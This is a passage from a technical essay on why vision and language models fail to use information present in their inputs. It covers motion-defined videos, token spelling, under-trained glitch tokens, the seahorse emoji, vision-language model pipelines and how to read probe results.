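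These videos show why an examiner must choose the pair in a collision test carefully. The dots are random, so two frames from videos of different words will almost certainly differ, and an examiner who picks frames carelessly will find no collision. But for any frame from a video of the word "cat", we can build a video of "dog" that contains exactly the same frame, by assigning the dots inside the outline of "dog" to the inside pattern and the rest to the outside pattern. The dots in the frame are equally likely under either word, so a single frame contains no evidence about which word it came from. The examiner has to look for a collision over everything else that could vary, including the noise.

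Several frames together do contain the word, and Upadhyay and colleagues checked whether the models failed because they received too few of them. People's accuracy was 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and zero at 1. The word may still have been recoverable at 1 frame per second, because frames a second apart can share dots that have moved, and a program that tried every displacement might find them. The four models in this test stayed at 0% at every rate, including 30, so too few frames can't explain their failure.

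Upadhyay and colleagues then ran a classical program that estimates how each part of an image moves between frames, and drew the boundaries it found over the noise. GPT-4o rose from 0% to 59.10%, and the open model Qwen2-VL-7B rose to 51.54%. Almost all of the gain came from words and objects. On moving scenes, where the program found only broken edges, the two models reached 3.51% and 1.75%. So the original video contained enough information to recover many shapes, and the models could recognise a shape once its outline was drawn. This suggests an unformed concept, where the frames contain the motion but no stage of the network computes it.

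Upadhyay and colleagues go further and attribute the failure to the models' architecture. Two models still scored 0% after training on up to 1,100 such videos, and two video and image encoders trained only to say whether a shape was present stayed near 50%, which is chance. Preprocessing is another possible cause. The dots were only one to three pixels wide in frames of 960 by 540 pixels, and the two encoders took clips at 256 by 256. If the software shrank the frames to that size, it averaged neighbouring dots together and may have removed much of the motion before the frames reached the network. Drawing thick boundaries on the frames would avoid that problem too. Comparing the shrunken frames directly would show how much of the failure comes from lost information.

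Later models can use the order of frames in easier material. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that scored 58.1% on a strict test with matched pairs of videos. Its score fell to 13.2%, about chance, when the frames were shuffled, and to 7.4% when it was given a single frame. Shuffling keeps every still image and destroys only the order, so the model's answers must have depended on order. Fine detail in motion seems harder. *The TIME Machine* (2026) found that a model trained on motion captures information that leading models trained on the appearance of frames miss.

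### Letters hidden inside tokens

Tokenization preserves the information needed to spell a word, even though people often say that language models can't see letters. A common word such as "language" usually reaches the model as a single token. The model looks up that token's number in a table and gets a vector, the token's *embedding*. The number itself, say 5,000, doesn't indicate that the word has two g's. But "language" and "luggage" have different numbers, and anyone with the vocabulary list can look up their letters, so the collision test shows no loss. The model has to learn the equivalent of that list from its training text.

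Models with about seven or eight billion parameters learn much of how their tokens are spelled. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four such models single tokens of at least five letters and asked for the letters one by one. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and Amber, the weakest model, 58.86%. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later letters.

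Hiraoka and Inui then looked for the letters in the embeddings. A linear probe couldn't extract them, so they trained a nonlinear probe for each letter position and tested it on tokens not seen in training. In three of the models, the first-letter probe was correct more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell steadily for later letters, well below the models' own accuracy. In Amber, even the first-letter probe did badly.

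They conclude that the embeddings don't fully encode spelling, which is right if it means that the vectors contain no general code for letters. The probe was tested on tokens it hadn't been trained on, so it could succeed only by finding such a code. A system that had memorised the spelling that goes with each vector would get every spelling right from the same embeddings, and the model's later layers can memorise spellings in this way. In terms of usable information, the letters are available to a system with a large memory but mostly unavailable to one that must generalise.

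The probes were much more accurate on later layers. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy jumped just before the middle of the network, and in the top layers of most models it was almost perfect. But these probes read the model's state just before it wrote the next letter, so near the top they may be detecting the upcoming output rather than a stored spelling.

Spelling is therefore an unformed concept at the input, and many models form it later, when the task calls for it. This also explains why models that can spell out a word often fail to name the letter at a given position, a pattern Hiraoka and Inui describe from earlier studies. Asking for the whole spelling first helps because it puts the letters into the text, where each can have its own token. Another option is to supply the letters at the input. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about characters to the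 embeddings and got consistent improvements at several model sizes, mostly on benchmarks with no obvious connection to spelling. This suggests that ordinary embeddings leave out something useful, though the gain could come as much from related word forms getting more similar vectors as from the letters themselves.

### Tokens that training never reached

A token can also have a vector that means almost nothing. *Byte-pair encoding*, the usual way to build a vocabulary, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Developers often do this on a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. If a username appears thousands of times in the first collection and hardly ever in the second, it gets its own token and vector, but training almost never adjusts that vector to fit the word. The best-known example of such an *under-trained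 token* is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front.

Land and Bartolo find such tokens by looking at the weights. In many models, the table of input vectors is separate from the table of output vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. In these models, an input vector changes only when its token appears in the text, though some training methods also shrink all weights slightly at every step. If a token never appears, its vector stays short or shrinks towards zero, so the token can be identified by its vector's length.

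When a model uses one table for both purposes, length is less reliable, and Land and Bartolo use direction. At every training step, the model learns to lower the scores of tokens that weren't the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer get the same push again and again, and their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference vector $u$. They then rank every token's vector $e_i$ by its cosine distance from $u$,

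$$1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert},$$

which is zero when the two point the same way. The most suspicious 2% go on to a test of behaviour. Land and Bartolo write repetitive prompts that would lead a model to produce a normal token with high probability, and they confirm a candidate if its probability stays below 1% on all of them.

OLMo's training data is public, so the method's scores could be compared with how often each token occurred in training, and the two matched closely. Running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, and running them on only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175, so the shortcut missed few.

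The number of confirmed under-trained tokens varied widely, from 6 in Jamba v0.1 and 10 in GPT-NeoX 20B to 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. It was usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX probably had so few because its developers built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same data. OLMo, which has the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, had more than 170. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2, although all three use the same tokenizer. An examiner therefore can't identify these tokens from the vocabulary alone.

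GlitchMiner, a later detection tool, uses gradients rather than such signs in the weights to search for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests every token in the vocabulary by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. If the model fails any of the three tasks, the token is classed as a *glitch token*. By this standard, 17.17% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary and 11.86% of those in Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens. The paper also cites reports of glitch tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

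The Llama figure is about 40 times the share that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the earlier Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies define a faulty token. Land and Bartolo's test mostly finds tokens whose vectors have no meaning, while Tang and colleagues also count tokens whose only fault is that they hide their spelling. A model can have a well-trained vector for such a word and use the word correctly, but still miscount its letters.

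*GlitchPatch* repairs glitch tokens without changing the model's weights, which helps locate the fault. The same text can usually be split in several ways, so Tang and colleagues tried feeding the model a glitch token's pieces in place of the token. They first deleted the rule that merges the pieces. This fixed 36.82% of Llama's glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones, because tokenizers build long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen, for example, the tokenizer needs the glitch token "rastructure" to build the normal token "Infrastructure". GlitchPatch instead keeps the rules, searches in advance for the best way to split each glitch token, and swaps in those pieces wherever the token appears. Across ten models, this fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens and broke no normal ones.

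Of the four cases, an under-trained token fits best as an unformed concept. It usually isn't lost information, since the token has its own number and vector. A reader could fairly object, though, that it looks more like misrepresentation than an unformed concept.

 

The objection has some force. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) reports that when asked to repeat the token " Nameeee", DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models treated it sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. The model must have some internal state for what it has just read, and that state is normally right but was wrong here. This is misrepresentation of the concept "what this passage is about", but the model never had a correct representation of the concept "this particular string", because training never linked the token's vector to the string. The second description predicts more, namely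 that the token will cause trouble in almost any sentence and that the same string will work once someone splits it into familiar pieces, which is largely what Tang and colleagues found.

For some under-trained tokens, the information that distinguishes them is nearly lost. If training shrinks the vectors of two unseen tokens almost to zero, the network receives nearly the same input for both, and rounding could make the inputs identical. An examiner can check for this by comparing the two vectors at the model's numerical precision.

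### An emoji that doesn't exist

A gap can also appear where the model's internal state becomes text. In 2025, people noticed that asking ChatGPT for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist in Unicode, could make it produce a long series of wrong emoji and retractions.

Theia Vogel examined language models with the *logit lens*, which applies a model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to see which tokens they already favour. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) recounts Vogel's main finding that the late layers build a state combining "seahorse" with "emoji". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation of why this produces the wrong emoji. To write "hello", a network has to build a state similar to the output vector for "hello", because the output layer compares the state with every token's vector and gives the closest match the highest score. For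 an emoji, the state is roughly the sum of the thing and "emoji". That works for a fish. For a seahorse, the network builds the sum in the same way, but there is no matching token, so a nearby one, such as a tropical fish or a horse, gets the highest score. The model then reads the wrong emoji as part of the text before it continues, which starts the run of corrections.

Collisions can also happen at the output. A model's internal states for a seahorse emoji and a fish emoji can both produce the fish emoji, so someone who sees only the fish can't tell which state produced it.

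Spicker concludes that the model's knowledge of the world is correct, that only its output vocabulary falls short, and that more facts in training wouldn't help. This seems wrong for two reasons. A tokenizer with a token for every byte can write any character that Unicode has numbered, even one without its own token, so the gap is in Unicode, not in the vocabulary. Other models also share that gap without the failure. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI, which can't write a seahorse emoji either, answered that there is no such emoji.

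ChatGPT, then, was wrong about whether the emoji exists. Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025), suggests that models may have learned the mistake from the many people who make it, or generalised from the other sea animals that do have emoji. That would make it a misrepresentation, which better information could correct. The evidence for this is behavioural, though. The logit lens found the combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", but a model would also need that combination to say that no such emoji exists.

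### Images that a classifier treats as the same

Image classifiers can ignore a difference that their preprocessing kept. This problem, called *excessive invariance*, came out of research on adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people don't notice but that make a classifier change its answer. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) studies excessive invariance as the opposite failure, in which someone alters an image enough that people would label it differently but the classifier's answer stays the same.

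The standard defence against the first failure can cause the second. *Adversarial training* teaches a classifier $f$ to give the same answer to every image $x'$ within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a training image $x$:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose $x$ is a handwritten 7, and removing its short top stroke gives a 1. If the two images are closer than $\varepsilon$, a classifier that satisfies this condition can't classify both correctly. A smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids the conflict but leaves the classifier vulnerable to larger adversarial changes.

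In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) found signs of this conflict in trained classifiers. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to change images slightly so that their true class changed. Adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate and less confident on training images that were close to their altered versions, and they did very badly on the altered versions. The link with closeness is a correlation, but the condition above predicts it.

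A constant answer could have three causes inside the classifier. The top stroke may have disappeared completely from the activations. The injectivity theorem doesn't rule this out, because many image classifiers use ReLU, which isn't real-analytic. The stroke may also still affect the activations without any variable tracking it, or a variable may track it but have no influence on the answer. Running the collision test on each layer's activations would identify the first cause, and identifying the other two would require probes and interventions.

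The 2023 study also tested training on both kinds of adversarial example as a repair. Training on both at once gave relatively high robustness to both, while training on one kind after the other worked less well. The study also found that the algorithm used in earlier work to produce altered images often labeled them wrongly, so it used human labels instead. If an altered 7 still looks like a 7 to people, a classifier that still answers 7 is correct and isn't showing excessive invariance.

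## Where vision-language models lose what is in the picture

A *vision-language model* takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Most of these models consist of three networks in sequence, and a mistake about something plainly visible could come from any of them or from preprocessing. The *image encoder* cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and outputs a vector for each. The *connector* converts those vectors into a form the language model can use. The *language model* then processes them together with the question and writes the answer. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately and join them afterwards.

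Researchers can find where a fact disappears by testing for it after each stage. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the averaged outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model, and compared the probes' results with the model's written answers. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that the probes weren't just memorising their training examples. The table gives their results for the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model.

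| Fact | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Probe on language model | Written answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed of dog | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Number of objects (1–4) | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

For dog breeds, the trouble clearly starts after the connector. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the connector's output can still identify the breed, but the language model mostly gets it wrong. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the data used to train the joined model, of which only 0.17% concerned dog breeds. A bigger language model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the related LLaVA-NeXT, going from seven to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of the written answers from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the connector probe's accuracy stayed at about 87%.

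The spatial results are stranger, because the model's answers are more accurate than the probe's. A larger LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of the spatial questions correctly, while a language model tested without any picture scored 25.6%, about chance. The language model gets the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained at least enough spatial information to support those answers. This counts against Chandhok and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder loses spatial information. The probe missed that information, probably because averaging the patch vectors removes most of the evidence about where in the picture each vector came from.

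### Was the encoder blind?

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on visual puzzles that a five-year-old could solve, and attributed the poor results to the language model's failure to turn visual features into correct answers. By contrast, *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) attributed models' visual errors to the encoder.

Most open models at the time used an encoder from CLIP, a system trained on pictures and their captions to give each picture a vector close to its caption's. *Eyes Wide Shut?* introduced *CLIP-blind pairs*, pictures that look different but get almost the same vector from CLIP. The paper compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures alone.

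The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right, and called the benchmark MMVP. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. The researchers also sorted the questions into nine kinds. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder, tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

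Two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are still different. If each has length 1, they are $\sqrt{2 - 2(0.95)} \approx 0.32$ apart, which may be enough for a later network to distinguish them. CLIP also compares pictures with captions using a single summary vector per picture, whereas LLaVA-1.5 takes in 576 patch vectors from the same encoder. A detail that is only weakly represented in the summary vector could still be easy to recover from the patch vectors.

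Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested this by comparing CLIP with models that use its encoder with its weights unchanged. They rewrote MMVP as a task of matching pictures to captions. CLIP matched 14.0% of the pairs, LLaVA-1.5 36.0%, and LLaMA-3-V 50.0%.

The difference was much larger on What'sUp, a set of photographs that differ only in how two objects are arranged, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. On the left–right pairs in one half of the set, CLIP got both pictures right 1.9% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5 did so 93.2% of the time. CLIP did much worse than guessing because it nearly always chose the same caption for both pictures, which gets one right and the other wrong. Its accuracy on single pictures was therefore close to half, at 49.0%.

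Li, Koh and Du then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector. It scored 8.7% on these pairs, while a version trained the same way with the patch vectors scored 68.9%. Training CLIP further on LLaVA-1.5's data, with the encoder still frozen, made no difference. So the encoder had distinguished left from right, but CLIP's way of comparing pictures with captions did not use that information.

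The reply is weaker for MMVP itself. A score of 36.0% isn't far above chance, and even LLaMA-3-V missed half the pairs. On the missed pairs, the encoder may have lost the detail, or the later stages may have failed to extract it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports that adding DINOv2's features to LLaVA improved its MMVP score, but this doesn't establish which happened, since a second encoder could help just by presenting the same detail in a form that is easier to use.

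### What changes at the connector

The connector has had less attention than the other two stages. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured how much it rearranges pictures relative to one another. They took each picture's $k$ nearest neighbours before and after the connector and computed the share that stayed the same:

$$R = \frac{|N_{\text{before}} \cap N_{\text{after}}|}{k}.$$

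In LLaVA and another model, Idefics2, 40 to 60% of the neighbours changed. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% did.

They call this information loss, though they say they use the term broadly. A point's nearest neighbours can change without any information being lost. For example, among three points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first point's nearest neighbour is the second. If we triple every first coordinate, the second point moves to (3, 0) and the third becomes the nearest, but dividing those coordinates by three recovers the original points.

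Li, Tang and colleagues used the vectors to search a collection of bird photographs for others of the same species. With LLaVA, the share of searches with a match among the top five results fell from 21.8% before the connector to 17.2% after it. With Qwen2.5-VL, whose neighbours had changed the most, it rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. They suggest that Qwen's vectors became more meaningful because its developers had trained the encoder along with the rest of the model.

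A second test, by Li, Tang and colleagues, comes closer to measuring loss. They trained a network, larger than the connector, to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output, and mapped where it failed. Asked "What is the fifth number?" about a photograph taken by a blind or partially sighted person, LLaVA wrongly answered "18". Several of the patches that contained the answer were among the hardest to reconstruct. Across the dataset, high reconstruction error in the patches containing the answer predicted wrong answers.

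Whether a connector permanently loses visual detail depends partly on its design. LLaVA's connector turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 4,096, which is four times as many numbers. Idefics2 reduces 576 vectors of 1,152 numbers to 64 vectors of 4,096, about 40% as many. A continuous function with fewer output dimensions than input dimensions must map some different inputs to the same output, though real photographs may never produce those inputs. Because LLaVA's connector expands its input, a poor reconstruction is more likely to mean that the detail is hard to read than that it is gone. Chandhok and colleagues' dog-breed probe, which lost only three points across LLaVA's connector, is consistent with this.

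### In the vectors but not in the answer

Several studies find that a fact reaches the language model and still has no effect on the answer. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the picture that a question was about and measured how far the model's predictions moved. If $f(\cdot \mid x, q)$ gives the probabilities of the next token for picture $x$ and question $q$, and $x_\sigma$ is the blurred picture, the measure is

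$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big),$$

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero when the blur changes nothing. Across six models and three benchmarks, it was below 0.05 for between 40% and 97% of the questions.

Zhang then took 83 questions on which one of the models, Qwen3-VL, had barely reacted to the blurring. Linear probes on each of the six models' encoders told the blurred pictures from the clean ones with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79. Yet blurring changed the models' most likely next token on only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change but the language model fails to pass it on.

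This evidence is weaker than it looks. A probe that guesses already scores 0.5, and one that detects that a dog is blurry may still be unable to tell which way it faces. An unchanged answer may also be correct, if the rest of the picture is enough to answer the question. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL made more mistakes on the questions where it was least sensitive to blur than on those where it was most sensitive (10.5% against none), but on MMVP it made fewer (15.0% against 25.0%). *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) avoids the problem of unchanged answers being correct by altering classic visual illusions so that the correct answer changes. Many models still gave the same answer as before.

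A better test has the probe and the model answer the same question. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) applied this test to computer-generated objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, shown from two sides. The task was to count the blocks of each colour, with credit only if every count was right. People succeeded 93.3% of the time, the best of 16 models 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B 3.0%. But a probe on the vectors entering Qwen's language model, trained on 800 such objects, got every count right for 65.0% of the test objects.

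The researchers then trained Qwen's language model on the same 800 objects without changing the encoder, and the score rose to 68.6%. Since the encoder was the same, the counts must have been recoverable from its output all along. Before this training, the counts seem to have been an unformed concept.

Learning to count did not make the model reliable on questions that depend on counts. When the researchers asked the trained model which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when they gave it its own counts as text. For objects where its counts were exactly right, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. Either the model had the counts while answering from the picture and didn't use them, or it computed them only when someone asked for them. The scores fit both explanations, so telling them apart would require looking inside the model.

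Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, examined models' internal states and found both kinds of failure in the same models. The task was to match a marked point in one picture with one of four labelled candidates in another. In the easier version, the second picture contained exact copies of the squiggles in the first. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right letter 41% of the time, but a probe on its internal state at the position where it writes the answer got 64%. Correcting for the model's preference for certain letters left a gap of about 21 points. Removing or amplifying the part of the state that the probe relied on changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. So the model represented the result of the comparison but did not use it, a failure that would have been easy to mistake for an inability to see the match.

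In the harder version, the model had to match corresponding parts of two different objects of the same kind, such as the same ear on two cats. It was right 43.8% of the time, and the probe at the answer position did no better. A probe that compared the marked regions directly did about 16 percentage points better than the answer-position probe, though it had the advantage of being told where the marked points were. The picture's vectors therefore contained the information needed for the match, but the result of the match never reached the position where the model answers, so for this task the match was an unformed concept.

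The attention mechanism consists of many parallel units called heads. Zhang found a small set of heads, 32 in Qwen and 16 in another model, that the models used to compare the two pictures. Blocking them lowered accuracy on the squiggles by 15 and 24 points. Training only these heads, which contain 0.02% of the parameters, raised accuracy on the harder task by 25 to 28 points.

Zhang's results also bear on a disagreement about how names for shapes help vision-language models. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that these models translate what is in a picture into words and then compare the words, so they do badly on shapes that have no name. Teaching a model made-up names for new shapes substantially closed the gap in performance between named and unnamed shapes. Zhang found that the gap between probe and answer was almost the same for squiggles as for nameable shapes. Names raised the probe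 and answer scores by a similar amount, so they seem to help the model compare the shapes but not report the result.

### Concepts that both halves know

A vision-language model can miss something that its encoder and its language model each handle well on their own. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) built such cases in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They took an encoder trained only to sort photographs into categories and joined it to a language model as LLaVA-1.5 does. Both could already handle concepts such as pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. The researchers removed every example of a few such concepts from the pictures and text used to train the two together, then asked the finished model what was in pictures of them.

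The model trained without examples of a concept named that concept 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on all the examples. In a much smaller model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. The larger model described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a colourful kite. Much of what the encoder had extracted was reaching the language model, but the encoder's category for pizza wasn't connected to the word, so it would be wrong to conclude that either part was unable to represent pizza.

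 In terms of the four cases it is an unused representation, and the repair is to supply paired examples.

Gideoni and colleagues trace the failure to a mismatch between how the two halves arrange concepts. Let $v_i$ be the encoder's vector for concept $i$ and $w_i$ the language model's. They prove that a linear map taking every $v_i$ to its $w_i$ exists exactly when every linear relation among the first set also holds in the second:

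$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \implies \sum_i a_i w_i = 0.$$

If the picture vector for "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes", the word vectors must add up in the same way for the two to match, but they often don't. Gideoni and colleagues tested models on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Every text model they tried put the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, and every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. The researchers expect the mismatch to persist in larger models, because pictures and text contain different information.

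Training on paired examples prevents this failure, so the mismatch between the encoder and the language model means only that a joined model won't automatically have a concept just because both halves have it. Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different encoders, and those whose encoders matched the language model better did better on MMVP and three other benchmarks of common visual failures. They caution that this is a correlation and that they haven't shown that fixing the mismatch reduces the failures.

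### Tracing one wrong answer

Some visual questions also need knowledge that isn't in the picture. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong answers to such questions with a decision tree of up to four tests. In one example, the model was shown a photograph of a pale tussock moth and asked, "What area is this insect native to?" It answered the East Coast of North America, but the moth is native to Europe and Asia.

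To test whether the model recognises a pale tussock moth, the researchers ask whether the picture shows one, then repeat the question with three wrong names. The model passes if it answers yes to the right name and no to the other three. Random yes-or-no guesses would pass one time in 16. The model recognised the moth, but in another example it answered that a photograph of Mukden Palace showed the Forbidden City.

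**If not, was the picture too poor?** The original photographs were clear, so Vo and colleagues took pictures that the model recognised and added blur, noise and compression until it no longer did. Those cases count as a *visual-evidence failure*. If the model fails on the clear original, as with the palace, the case counts as an *unknown entity*.

**If the model recognises the moth, is its answer right?** A correct answer counts as *success*. This answer was wrong, so one more test follows.

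The researchers then name the moth in the question, asking where the pale tussock moth is native to while the picture is still in view. A correct answer would mean that the model has the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture, which makes it an *unrecallable fact*. If the model is wrong again, the fact would count as an *unknown fact*.

Vo and colleagues ran four open models on about 7,000 questions, after removing any that a model could answer from a blank picture. Unknown facts were usually the largest group, at 51% to 64% of questions about plants and animals and about 37% of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Unrecallable facts made up 13% to 21%. Earlier work they cite suggests that these occur because the language model identifies the thing in the picture too late in its sequence of layers to look up facts about it.

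An unrecallable fact resembles an unused representation, but the tree isn't enough to confirm that it is one. Vo and colleagues call their labels operational, meaning that each one records how the model did on a test without establishing the cause. A model could pass the first test with only a rough idea of the moth, good enough to reject three other insects but too vague to retrieve the right facts. Those facts would then be labeled "unrecallable" even though the model's weakness was in recognition.

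The labels are still useful for choosing a repair. Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict the outcome from the model's internal state before it answered, then used GPT-5 to make the matching repair: restoring the picture, identifying the thing in it, putting its name into the question, or supplying relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. In most settings, supplying facts produced the largest share of the gain, and it would help with many questions even if the diagnosis were wrong. The probes were also barely better than chance at telling facts the model didn't know from facts it couldn't recall. The gain is therefore good evidence that the repairs work, but weaker evidence that the tree finds the right fault.

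### What current benchmarks can locate

The strongest models still miss things that people see easily. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that three people all answered correctly and that nobody could answer from the text alone. They gave each of eight models three tries per question and counted one correct try as a solution. GPT-6 Astra solved the most questions, 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. These scores don't describe everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably.

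One benchmark question asks how many eggs three trays can hold. A wrong number could mean that resizing blurred the hollows together, that the encoder or connector lost some of them, that the language model miscounted, or that it counted the visible eggs instead of the hollows. All four give the same kind of error. Su and colleagues acknowledge that failures on the benchmark don't establish causes.

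Outsiders can't probe the strongest models, because the companies behind them don't release their internal states. Chandhok and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4V and Gemini for that reason. Outsiders can still change the input. In the study of coloured blocks, laying the same blocks out flat raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 3.0% to 52.4%, so counting colours was not the only difficulty. Correct answers also need checking this way, because on one multiple-choice test in that study, a model scored 100% without any pictures by always choosing the third option.

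## What a failed probe shows

Researchers with access to a model's internal states usually read them with probes. A probe can fail where the model succeeds, as one did with left and right in LLaVA. What a failure means depends largely on how the researchers trained and scored the probe.

### Training and scoring a probe

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used a typical procedure to test whether an image classifier had a concept of snakes. They ran 4,374 photographs, half of them of snakes, through the classifier and recorded its activations $h$ at one layer. A probe then computes $w \cdot h + b$ and labels the photograph "snake" if the result is positive. Training the probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the classifier. They then scored the probe on 170 new photographs.

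The simplest measure of a probe is its accuracy, which means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. Guessing gets 50% here, but if nine photographs in ten showed no snake, a probe that always answered "no snake" would get 90%. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen snake photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph of something else. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe, whatever the proportion of snake photographs.

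The test examples also have to be different enough from the training examples. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Every AI text was a counterpart of a human original, so Laubrock put each original and its counterparts in one group and tested the probes only on groups left out of training. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by picking up on the topic.

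### Why a probe scores at chance

Suppose a probe for lamp colour is right half the time on a balanced test. The driving network may have no variable for lamp colour, but an examiner has to rule out at least four other explanations before concluding that.

The probe may have read the wrong layer. The snake probes of Konz and colleagues did better in deeper layers and found almost nothing in the earliest ones. Probes for a simpler visual pattern, a boundary between fine and coarse texture, did best in the middle of the network and worse at both ends. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for a language model's uncertainty held up better on new kinds of data when they read the middle layers instead of the last one. In text, the probe may also have read the wrong token. No state before the word "Latvia" can contain the truth value of "The city of Riga is in Latvia",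 and the state at the full stop, where most truth probes are applied, need not contain it either.

A probe may fail because it is too simple. A linear probe gets no usable information about the exclusive-or of two coin flips, even when the model's state contains both flips. Linear probes also have trouble with curved arrangements. If a concept lies along a circle in activation space, a weighted sum measures only the straight-line distance across it, so two groups can never appear further apart than the diameter, however far apart they are along the curve.

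There may be too little data. If a probe gets 52% on 400 balanced examples, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is roughly

$$0.52 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{400}} = 0.52 \pm 0.049,$$

or about 47% to 57%. That is compatible with a useless probe, but also with one that is right 56% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a true 52% from 50%, an examiner needs about 4,900 test examples. And this counts only luck in the test set. A probe trained on too few examples will also be worse than the best linear reader of the same states.

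Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, treat this as a problem for anyone auditing a model for social bias. When every sentence states a person's gender, probes separate the two classes almost perfectly. Realistic text is harder, because most sentences don't mention gender at all. Suppose 30% do, and the network separates those perfectly. The AUC compares one sentence from each class, and in $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of such pairs neither sentence contains a clue, so the probe can only guess. The best possible AUC is then

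$$1 - \frac{0.49}{2} = 0.755,$$

even though nothing is wrong with the network or the probe. Hai and Li also calculate how common the clues must be before an audit of a given size can detect them at all. Below that threshold, they argue, the auditor should report "underpowered", not "unbiased". Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples.

So a low score has to be read against what the input makes possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The *floor* is the score that some simple description of the input already achieves, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

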